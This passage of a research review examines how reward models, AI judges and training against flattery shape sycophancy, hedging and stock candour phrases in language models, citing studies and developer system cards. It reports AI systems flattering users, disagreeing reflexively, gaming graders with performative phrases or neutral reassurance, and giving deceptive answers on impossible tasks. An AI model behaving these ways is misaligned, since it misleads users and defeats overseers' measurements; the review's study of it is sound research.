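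Leng and colleagues used a more selective correction. They continued training a reward model on copies of the same answers with different stated confidence, so that it would score high confidence above low confidence on winning answers and the reverse on losing ones. The retrained model did score low confidence higher on losing answers, and it ranked answers without confidence lines about as well as before. Policies trained on its scores also stated confidence that matched their accuracy more closely. Because the method ties confidence to quality instead of removing it from the score, it doesn't require choosing a correction strength, as projection does. However, it relies on raters' preferences, and an answer that lost a comparison is not necessarily wrong. If raters had preferred agreement, the method would train the reward model to favour confident agreement.

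### AI judges

When AI judges label the preference pairs, the reward model can learn their response to tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on pairs with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o added hedges or confident phrases to the answers, and people checked that the edited answers read naturally and were as accurate as before. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

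| Judge | Both answers plain | Right answer hedged | Right answer with confident phrase | Wrong answer with confident phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 67.4% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 95.1% |

All five AI judges penalised hedges most, but they also penalised confident phrases. A wrong answer was easier to reject when it included a confident phrase than when it was stated plainly.

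In a second test, the judge also received a reference answer and only had to classify another answer as correct or incorrect. Hedging should hardly matter here, yet GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no hedge and 73.7% when they did. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo, however, accepted slightly more correct answers when they contained hedges. All the judges are old models, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so current judges may well do better.

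The penalty on confident phrases may partly reflect awkward writing. One of the altered answers reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which is unnatural English. An answer with an assertive tone throughout could score better than one with a confident phrase inserted. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested the effect of tone by making one of two candidate answers more assertive. The size of the effect depended on how the judge was set up. The probability of a verdict for the more assertive answer shifted by about 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary judging method, 8 to 14 points with the most susceptible method, and at most 2 points with the most resistant.

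A third comparison, in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), had seven language models grade confident and hedged answers to job interview questions. All seven gave the confident versions higher average scores, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. The difference was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, one of the biggest models tested. But some of the paired answers differ in content as well as tone. For example, the confident explanation of Big-O notation adds that the notation helps engineers evaluate performance.

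Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the vaguer answer much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. AI judges had a similar bias. A policy trained on such scores would score higher by making a broad claim that is hard to falsify than by giving a specific answer and admitting that it might be wrong.

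Some scoring methods may reward explicit hedges even without a correction against agreement. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images with a judge that compares individual claims. Its developers worried that a model could game such a judge by hedging systematically, so they allowed each caption a number of free hedges that grows with its length and multiplied the reward by e^(−0.1) for every hedge beyond that. One extra hedge lowers the reward by about 10%, and five lower it by about 39%. The existence of this penalty doesn't establish how often models would hedge this way without it.

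### Human raters

People with an answer key seem to ignore tone. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, nine people took the reference-answer test and correctly judged 87.3% of plain answers, 87.3% of those with confident phrases and 87.0% of those with hedges. The sample was only 100 questions, but the contrast with the AI judges is large.

Tone has more influence when there is no answer key. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

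Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. This figure does not isolate the effect of tone, because the instructions also changed what the models said. Under the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%, and answers tended to be shorter. Assertive answers may therefore have deserved some of their higher ratings.

Preference data contain a weaker form of the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in four public datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model, and found them in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%, compared with 2.72% in chosen ones). Raters seem to have disliked hedges without favouring confident phrases, though the chosen and rejected answers differed in many other ways.

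An experiment in the same study suggests a reason. Participants saw only the opening of an answer to a hard trivia question and had to decide whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings almost 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. If readers already take a plain answer as confident, adding "I'm certain" gains little and may sound odd, while a hedge makes the answer seem less confident.

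### Disagreement phrases and corrective framing

None of these studies tests how "I have to push back on that", "to be honest" or "Many people get this wrong" affects the score when the answer stays the same. The closest result is a single example in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), in which a reward model scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" received the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the running score fell during the uninformative opening, then rose sharply at the correct answer. This suggests that filler can lower the score slightly, but an opening that claims to correct the user conveys something that "It is" does not.

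Before a reward model is corrected against agreement, stock disagreement could raise or lower a response's score, depending on which of the measured features it most resembles. It might score below a plain answer if it acts like an added phrase, as confident phrases did with the five AI judges, or above one if it acts as part of an assertive tone, as in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. When the user has just stated an opinion, the reward model's bias toward agreement would also lower the score, and a correction would remove that disadvantage. Corrective framing such as "Many people get this wrong" avoids some of this conflict because it presents the answer as expert knowledge without accusing the user of anything. It could therefore raise scores even before the correction, but this is a guess from related evidence.

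Fein and colleagues' templates could be used to test these phrases by changing only the opening. The same right and wrong answers could follow "I have to push back on that", a neutral opening of equal length, or no opening, with a user who is right, wrong or silent about the answer. If a phrase raised the score of a wrong answer above both alternatives, a model could earn more reward by adding that phrase to wrong answers. Running the test before and after a correction for agreement would show whether the correction had created the reward for the phrase or left an existing one in place.

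Most uncorrected reward models penalise hedges so heavily that a policy has a strong incentive to drop them. A correction for agreement would have to reverse that penalty before false modesty could raise a policy's reward. Projection showed that a correction aimed directly at hedges can reverse the penalty for some answers, but no one has measured whether a correction aimed at agreement changes how hedges are scored. For now, a policy seems more likely to imitate honesty by firmly correcting the user than by feigning doubt, because reward models and judges already tend to score firm answers above hedged ones.

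## Models trained or told to agree less: better judgement or reflexive disagreement

A policy that stops giving in to mistaken users may have become better at judging what users claim, or it may give less weight to anything a user says. Either change raises its score on the usual tests of sycophancy, in which the user is always wrong. To tell the two changes apart, researchers also need to test the policy with users who are right.

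Several teams have tried to make policies agree less through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, prompting or steering (shifting a model's activations while it runs). None of them used a reward model corrected against agreement. Their results show what can happen to a policy under pressure not to agree, but are only indirect evidence of how training with a corrected reward model would change it.

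### When the user supplies the right answer

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models of about seven billion parameters each. They took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly, asked it the question again with "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure" added, and counted how often it accepted the correction.

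The table shows these acceptance rates alongside the models' accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer. The fine-tuning row covers models trained on synthetic examples of disagreement with false claims. GRPO is the training method from the length-penalty experiment, used here with a reward only for correct final answers. SMART is the method Beigi and colleagues propose.

| Method | Wrong user: Llama 2 | Wrong user: Mistral | Wrong user: Qwen2.5 | Right user: Llama 2 | Right user: Mistral | Right user: Qwen2.5 |
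|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no suggestion | 48.9% | 48.4% | 56.7% | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 6.8% | 8.1% | 11.5% | – | – | – |
| Step-by-step prompt | 4.2% | 9.3% | 7.5% | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree | 20.1% | 23.8% | 21.6% | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 28.0% | 31.4% | 37.0% | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 48.4% | 42.6% | 50.3% | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

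The models fine-tuned to disagree accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of the valid corrections. There is no acceptance rate for the models without this fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of the reluctance came from it. The nearest comparison is with models given the step-by-step prompt, which doesn't change their weights. Their acceptance rates were 27 to 40 percentage points higher than those of the fine-tuned models, though the prompt itself may make a model more willing to go along with the user.

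The fine-tuning seems to have reduced the user's influence in general, without making the model much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The fine-tuned models did not ignore users entirely. Llama 2 regained about 13 of the 42 points of accuracy it had lost when users were wrong, and still accepted a third of the valid corrections. A model that ignored users would have regained all 42 points and accepted almost no corrections.

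A high acceptance rate for correct suggestions is hard to interpret in this test, because the user gives no reasons and the model has just failed to answer correctly. The model may recognise the right answer once someone names it, or it may defer to users whenever it is unsure. Wrong suggestions on the same 1,000 cases would separate these explanations, but the analysis doesn't include any.

SMART accepted 64.8 to 79.6% of valid corrections and restored most of the accuracy that mistaken users had cost. It trains the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. A tree search first builds many lines of reasoning for each question, branching more widely where the model is uncertain. Each step then earns a reward for the uncertainty it removes:

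step reward = H(before the step) − H(after the step)

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers, which is high when the probability is spread over many answers and zero when it is all on one. A correct final answer earns a further point. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring lines of reasoning more likely. Fine-tuning on the same reasoning without reinforcement learning worked much less well, raising accuracy when the user was mistaken to only 23 to 33%.

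These rewards don't depend on whether an answer sounds candid, since a stock phrase that leaves the model's predictions unchanged earns nothing. But they could still encourage reflexive disagreement, because Beigi and colleagues define the training problem so that the user is always wrong and rejecting the user's suggestion always helps. If a question has four equally likely options, ruling out the user's choice cuts the entropy from 2 bits to 1.58 and earns 0.42. Finding the right answer among the other three earns the remaining 1.58, so most of the reward comes from solving the question.

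GRPO has no such step rewards, and the models trained with it accepted only 36 to 50% of valid corrections. If users are never right in the training data, a policy can earn some of its reward for correctness just by rejecting what they say. The same problem arises when every winning answer in a preference dataset contains a disagreement phrase.

The models' learned resistance also depended on the user's wording. In a separate test where the user challenged a correct answer, Llama 2 trained with GRPO answered truthfully 36.6% of the time when asked if it was sure, the standard challenge. The rate fell to 16.7% when the user instead said "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect". With SMART, it fell from 51.6% to 38.9%.

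### Resisting users and resisting evidence

A model that discounts what users say might also discount better evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this with four frontier models and two small open ones in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). They asked multiple-choice questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's first answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a software tool. The model's first answer was right and the claim was wrong on half of the questions, and the reverse was true on the other half.

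Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the claim came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. By the usual measure Opus 5 is much less sycophantic, but it also gave a trustworthy source little more weight than an unsupported opinion.

Models may differ in this way because some hold their first answers more firmly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore also compared each model with itself, before and after adding system prompts against sycophancy. They also tried steering the open models. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet the models also adopted fewer claims from trustworthy sources. Across these interventions, the drop in adopting users' claims correlated with the drop in adopting sources' claims at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

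These correlations compare adoption of users' claims with adoption of sources' claims. Each adoption rate averages over right and wrong claims, so the correlations don't directly compare resistance to wrong claims with acceptance of right ones. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the two drops were equally large. If adoption of users' claims fell by 10, 20 and 30 points while adoption of sources' claims fell by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect even though the drops for sources were small.

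The same researchers found more direct evidence inside the two open models. For each weight w, they estimated how much the model's loss on 512 sycophantic answers would rise if they set w to zero:

estimated rise = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model finds an answer unlikely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the others to zero, out of billions. The models gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on general tasks. But they also accepted fewer corrections from trustworthy sources when their first answer was wrong.

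The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from trustworthy sources, with no user opinion in the prompt. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and learning from evidence seem to share some weights but not all. Training against a corrected reward model could therefore weaken both, though nobody has tested this. The overlap may be limited to factual questions, since the researchers found no consistent sign that flattering a user's work or approving of a user's conduct shared the mechanism.

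*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between resisting unsupported pressure and responding to real evidence in methods that retrain the model. The trade-off often persisted even when the researchers optimised for both goals at once. Steering that tried to separate the two behaviours brought modest gains, which varied between models.

Part of the trade-off may come from the test format. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the size of the trade-off depends on how much a model can write before answering. A model that can reason first can treat even a challenge with no supporting argument as a reason to check its work, and sometimes correct a mistake. Tests that require an immediate answer may therefore be poor predictors of how models behave in ordinary conversations.

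### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested whether a plain instruction could reduce sycophancy in six models. They used 500 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. To each they added an opinion with no argument behind it, such as "It is certainly the case", or its opposite. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

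S = log₁₀ (share of yes answers when the user leans towards yes / share of yes answers when the user leans towards no)

A model that answers yes 60% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second scores log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of zero means that the user's opinion made no difference overall, and a negative score means that the model tends to contradict the user. The score can therefore detect a model that answers no because the user said yes. The acceptance test with valid corrections can't identify such a model, because models that ignore the user fail it too.

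The instruction was not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. It reduced the score in some models, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and Claude Haiku 4.5 more likely to contradict the user. The paper describes Claude Opus 4.6 as partly corrected in one place and overcorrected in another. Across the models, the instruction helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest.

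Bhalla and Gligorić's alternative gives the model ten worked examples, each with five steps. The model identifies the user's suggestion, considers what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and consults its general knowledge. It then decides what it would say without any suggestion and gives a final answer. When users sounded certain, this brought the score to 0.02 for Claude Opus, 0.06 for Llama and 0.01 for Mistral Large 3. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37.

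Claude Haiku again overcorrected. With the worked examples, it scored −0.37 when the user sounded certain, meaning it said yes about 2.4 times as often to users who insisted on no as to users who insisted on yes. The examples changed little there, since it had scored −0.35 without any instruction, but its average over all levels of certainty fell from −0.06 to about −0.23.

Grammar may explain part of this. Without any instruction, Haiku's score was lowest, at −0.97, when the user phrased a confident opinion as a negative question. If a user asks something like "Isn't that certainly not true?", a one-word "yes" may express agreement but would be scored as contradiction.

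A model could also reach a score of zero by ignoring everything the user adds. To check for this, Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, along with the worked examples. The model still responded to the evidence, which is encouraging, but they report this check only for Sonnet, not for Haiku, where overcorrection was worst.

They also warn that models fine-tuned to do well on such a benchmark may learn superficial habits, such as "always disagreeing or hedging", instead of better calibration. Their own test can't show whether this happens, because the models answered with a single word or filled in a fixed five-step form, and neither format leaves room for a phrase such as "I have to push back on that".

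### Training a model to answer consistently

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains the user's opinion. One version trains the model to repeat the answer it gave without the opinion, and another trains it to match the internal activations it had without the opinion. Neither needs a reward model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the two versions worked equally well against sycophancy. However, the method assumes that the model behaves well when the opinion is absent.

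Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested models that did not meet this assumption. They first made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. SMART's training data has a similar problem, except that the user is always wrong. A policy can do well on either dataset without checking the user's claim.

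Consistency training made these models more likely to confirm wrong answers. Matching activations raised the rate by 18.8 percentage points on average, and repeating answers raised it by 10.0 points, although the second result was not statistically significant. The danger appears smaller for ordinary assistants. Consistency methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, but the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was almost zero.

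In one of the comparisons, Africa and Mani used an ordinary Skywork reward model to select among the sycophantic models' answers, then fine-tuned the models on the selected answers. This also increased sycophancy. Fine-tuning on the models' own answers without any selection changed sycophancy by only −0.7 points, so the selection appears to matter. But the reward model had not been corrected against agreement, so the result confirms that an ordinary reward model can increase sycophancy but doesn't test whether the correction helps.

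### Criticism and neutrality in personal advice

Relationship advice can seldom be checked against a correct answer. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have the model consider the other people involved. For each dispute, a frozen copy of the model lists people affected by the user's conduct and judges whether each of them, and the user, would accept or veto various answers. The method, PlurPO, then trains the model directly on pairs of answers to favour one that everyone accepts over one that someone vetoes, without a separate reward model.

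The main results come from Qwen3-8B. On general advice questions, its endorsement rate fell from 82.6% to 48.6%, close to the 49.6% for answers written by people. But this rate covers only answers that explicitly endorse or criticise the user's action. The published rates and sample sizes make it possible to work out roughly how all the answers divide:

| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After PlurPO | Written by people |
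|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorse | 95 | 137 | 190 |
| Criticise | 20 | 145 | 193 |
| Neutral | 39 | 56 | 95 |
| Implicitly endorse | 846 | 662 | 522 |

Explicit endorsement became more common after training, but the endorsement rate fell because criticism became about seven times as common. About two-thirds of the answers still endorsed the user implicitly. The trained model moved closer to the human figures in every row, which is better than a general shift towards disagreement. But matching the totals doesn't show that the model criticised the users who deserved it.

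Disputes posted to the Reddit forum on personal conduct offer a partial check because other users have given a verdict on each one. The trained model excused fewer posters whom the forum had blamed, but it also blamed more posters whom the forum had cleared. Its overall score still improved, so it was not just blaming everyone. On pairs of posts that told the same story from opposite sides, it was about as likely to blame both narrators as to clear both.

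Training also led the model to answer sometimes as one of the people in the story, describing its own hurt feelings, instead of as an assistant. This happened in 26.7% of answers to statements of harmful intent, until an extra round of training reduced the rate to 4.9%. On general advice questions, the endorsement rate fell with each pass of training, from 83.4% to 70.1% and then 45.0%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, in which case further training could make the model more critical than people are.

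For comparison, another copy of the model was trained to be neutral. An AI judge labelled its answers, and training favoured the neutral ones. The share of its answers to statements of harmful intent that the judge labelled neutral rose from 33% to 96%. But this model was more likely than the PlurPO model to accept users' framing and validate their feelings. When a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, it replied, "Your feelings are valid", and did not address the cheating.

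This is the closest result so far to a trained policy that appears independent but isn't. The judge's labels penalised open approval, and the policy avoided the penalty by using neutral wording while still reassuring the user. But neutral wording, like vagueness, is not a candour marker. The reassurance may also be left over from the original model, which was already sycophantic, rather than learned in the new training.

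### The missing experiment

The studies differ in where their training signal came from and in whether their answers had room for candour markers.

| Study | How the policy changed | Source of the training signal | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Correct answers and reduced uncertainty | Reasoning and an answer |
| Shapira, Cheng and Orgad | Prompts, steering, removal of weights | No further training | Multiple choice |
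| Bhalla and Gligorić | Prompts | No further training | One word or a fixed form |
| Africa and Mani | Fine-tuning | The model's own outputs; an ordinary reward model in one comparison | Free text |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Training on preference pairs | The model's simulated judgements; an AI judge for the neutral version | Free text |

None of these teams reports counting hedges, stock disagreement phrases or corrective framing in the free-text answers. Such counts would show whether pressure against agreement tends to make models use these features more, but not whether a corrected reward model has the same effect.

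The earlier experiments that optimised policies against reward models corrected for agreement or length did not count markers either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) links reward hacking to weasel wording and empty rhetoric as well as sycophancy, which is a reason to expect more than one habit. However, it attributes these habits to reward hacking in general, not to a correction against agreement.

No published study appears to have optimised a policy against an agreement-corrected reward model and counted candour markers in the policy's own answers. Africa and Mani could run a first version with few additions to their method, since they already use a reward model to select answers for fine-tuning. They could run that step twice, once with the ordinary reward model and once with a corrected copy, and count the markers in each resulting policy's answers.

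## What developers report about models trained against flattery

Companies that sell chat models have trained against flattery on a larger scale than any of these research teams. Some have published what they rewarded, what they measured afterwards and which side effects they noticed. Their reports cover widely used models but rarely come with the reward model, the training data or a copy of the model from before the change.

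### Kimi K2 and the ban on opening praise

The closest documented case is Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not the quality of advice or creative writing, so the model graded its own answers to requests of the second kind (Bai, Bao and colleagues, *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). It wrote several answers, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs against written rubrics. The critic served as a reward model because its ranking determined the reward.

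In an appendix, Bai and colleagues list two rules meant to stop the policy from gaming the critic. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is good. A broader rubric penalizes unwarranted flattery anywhere in the answer, and another requires a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice.

Bai and colleagues then warn that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident and assertive even when the question is ambiguous, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. They attribute this to the preference for single answers and a ban on disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", but neither of the printed rules mentions hedges. The published list may be incomplete, or the critic may have counted a hedge as the model commenting on its own answer.

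A small example shows how such a ban would work. Suppose the policy writes four answers with the same content, two plain and two hedged. The critic always prefers plain to hedged and is otherwise indifferent. If the reward is the share of comparisons an answer wins, with ties counting as half, then

plain: (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.83  hedged: (0 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.17

Training would make the plain answers more likely even if all four answers were wrong, because the rewards would be the same. A critic that could detect errors would do better, and Moonshot kept updating its critic on tasks with checkable answers to improve its judgement. But the answer to a solved mathematics problem seldom needs a hedge, so the critic probably learned little from those tasks about when doubt is justified.

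Bai and colleagues acknowledge that hedges can express real humility, but their framework often penalises them as uninformative or performative. The ban therefore discourages honest doubt as well as false modesty. It pushes the policy towards sounding sure, which fits the earlier finding that reward models score firm answers above hedged ones. The printed rubrics don't reward disagreeing with the user, so the case offers little evidence about stock disagreement phrases.

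The developers also give only a warning about the side effect, not a measurement. Kimi K2 correctly answered 31.0% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, but that figure doesn't separate confident errors from admissions of ignorance. Some users' experiences fit the warning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Kimi K2* complained that the model readily made up facts at the edge of its knowledge. In *Kimi K2 personal review part 1*, a user who tried the model because it didn't flatter wished that its developers could control its hallucinations. Models trained without such a rubric invent facts too, so these anecdotes can't show that the rubric was responsible.

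### GPT-5 and a sycophancy score in the reward

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the new version was too eager to validate users. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of stock phrasing and sycophancy, points out that standard evaluations and preference signals had both missed the problem. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the training reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the results.

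On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5. It was 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers. The improvement seems to have carried over to real conversations. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

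OpenAI does not say whether the grader that supplied the reward also scored the tests. If it did, a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would score better in both training and the tests. The sycophancy results also don't show how often the model resisted users who were right or hedged needlessly. Better judgement, reflexive disagreement or a less warm tone could each have lowered the sycophancy score.

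Other results in the card are evidence against a collapse in accuracy like the one under the length penalty. OpenAI reports the shares of right and wrong answers on SimpleQA. If both are shares of all questions, the model declined to answer the rest, and the last two columns below can be calculated from these figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
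| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half of the questions. Its error rate was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its accuracy was only two points lower, so it mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. If it had only learned to sound candid, it would still have given those wrong answers, with a hedge in front. But OpenAI also trained these models to hallucinate less, so the sycophancy reward may not have contributed to the change.

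OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because it had disabled a tool the model needed, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. When the browsing tools were broken, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. When an image was missing, the rates were 9% and 87%.

This reward is harder to earn just by sounding honest, because OpenAI knew that the tasks were impossible and the admissions were true. A model could still learn to say too often that it can't do a task. A deception rate measured only on impossible tasks would not reveal this, because a model that always gave up would score zero.

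Some users disliked GPT-5's tone, which they found colder and less encouraging than GPT-4o's, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers, according to SQ Magazine. In August 2026, OpenAI announced more reliable facts and more focused answers in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The updated model also corrects users when agreement would not be useful, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*. These accounts describe intended behaviour and don't show how often the corrections are right.

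### When pushback goes too far

In a December 2025 post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic wrote that it had emphasised pushback when training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and that in testing this could feel excessive to the user. Anthropic reduced this tendency in the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

Only one of two tests showed the difference clearly. In the first, Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models and had newer models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. The second was an audit in which one model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the conversation. All three models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. A developer who ran only the audit would have had little reason to suspect that one of the three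 pushed back too much.

Anthropic attributes the results on real conversations to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. The percentages aren't simple failure rates, because Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without selecting those that had gone wrong, and some may have needed no correction. It also doesn't report how often pushback was unwarranted. A correction can annoy a user and still be right, so "excessive" corrections aren't necessarily the reflexive disagreement found in controlled studies.

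A later Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance used a classifier to detect sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then applied these findings in training. In a stress test on conversations where Claude had previously been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Anthropic described the new training as one of several causes.

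The classifier's criteria are sensible, but a policy could meet some of them in appearance only. Pushback is good only when the user is wrong, and frankness is partly a matter of tone. An unreliable grader might reward an answer for opening with "I have to push back on that" even if the rest of the answer gave in. Anthropic has not reported such errors, and a grader that reads the whole conversation may well avoid them. Publishing a count of unwarranted objections alongside the falling sycophancy rate would settle whether the policy meets the criteria in appearance only.

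### Measures in the 2026 system cards

Wu and colleagues examined the documentation of eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. The most detailed they describe is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Over roughly 4,000 automated investigations per model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

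Including contrition is useful because a model can add an exaggerated apology to any answer as a show of humility. However, the definition covers only one direction of error, so a model that contradicted every user without praise or apology would also score close to 1.

The other developers' measures are less relevant to this question. Google's model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash assess tone only in refusals. An OpenAI note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna gives selected before-and-after examples of stock wording but doesn't report how often it occurs. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.7 has no general measure of verbal habits. Wu and colleagues describe no measure that reports a sycophancy score alongside a rate of needless hedging or excessive pushback.

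### Counting "honest caveat"

Researchers have systematically counted the words that language models overuse, but mostly in scientific writing. In work that Wu and colleagues review, Juzek and Ward identified 21 such words in 2024. A year later, Kobak and colleagues used changes in vocabulary across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. No comparable series appears to exist for candour markers in deployed models' answers.

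There are plenty of anecdotes. A June 2026 list of Claude's stock phrases on slhck.info includes "Honest caveat", which announces candour much as a stock disagreement phrase does. The Reddit user veryslowclapper, in *Annoying AI tell that seems to have spiked recently*, tried to measure the trend by comparing the number of Google results for the phrase in different periods, and reported a recent spike. But result counts are rough, and they include pages complaining about the phrase. They also don't show which model, if any, wrote a page.

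A writer for Android Authority described "honest notes" and excessive pushback from recent Claude models. In one exchange about a story, Claude objected to a claim in the plot as though the writer had presented it as fact. That looks like disagreement with something the user never asserted, but it is a single conversation.

Other complaints may be about honesty that users didn't want. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.8 was more likely to flag uncertainty about its work and less likely to make unsupported claims. In Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade*, one user missed the days when Claude "was just wrong sometimes and didn't tell me about it", but the flags were working as intended if they were accurate.

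Wu and colleagues therefore propose recording both how many answers contain a phrase and how many use it without good reason. Suppose the share of answers containing "honest caveat" rose from 5% to 20%. That figure alone would not show whether the added uses were warranted. If the share using it without good reason rose only from 4% to 5%, most of the increase would be useful, but if that share rose from 4% to 19%, the increase would be padding.

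Counts over time also require a record of exactly which model produced the answers. On 25 September 2026, Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service to reduce repeated tool calls, but kept the same name. Answers from before and after that date therefore come from two different models.

### Where a stock phrase comes from

Even a reliable count would not reveal whether a reward model had taught the phrase. A company may change the underlying model, the example answers, the reward and the instructions between two releases. Suppose a released model uses "honest caveat" in 20% of its answers. It may have learned that rate from example answers during supervised fine-tuning, with a reward that was indifferent to the phrase. Or fine-tuning may have left the rate at 5%, and a bonus of 0.78 points in the reward raised it to 20% at β = 0.5, since

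e^(0.78/0.5) ≈ 4.75 and 4.75 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.25 = 0.20 / 0.80

Users would see the same behaviour under either explanation. Outsiders could tell the explanations apart by testing the model as it stood between the two stages, but they seldom have access to it.

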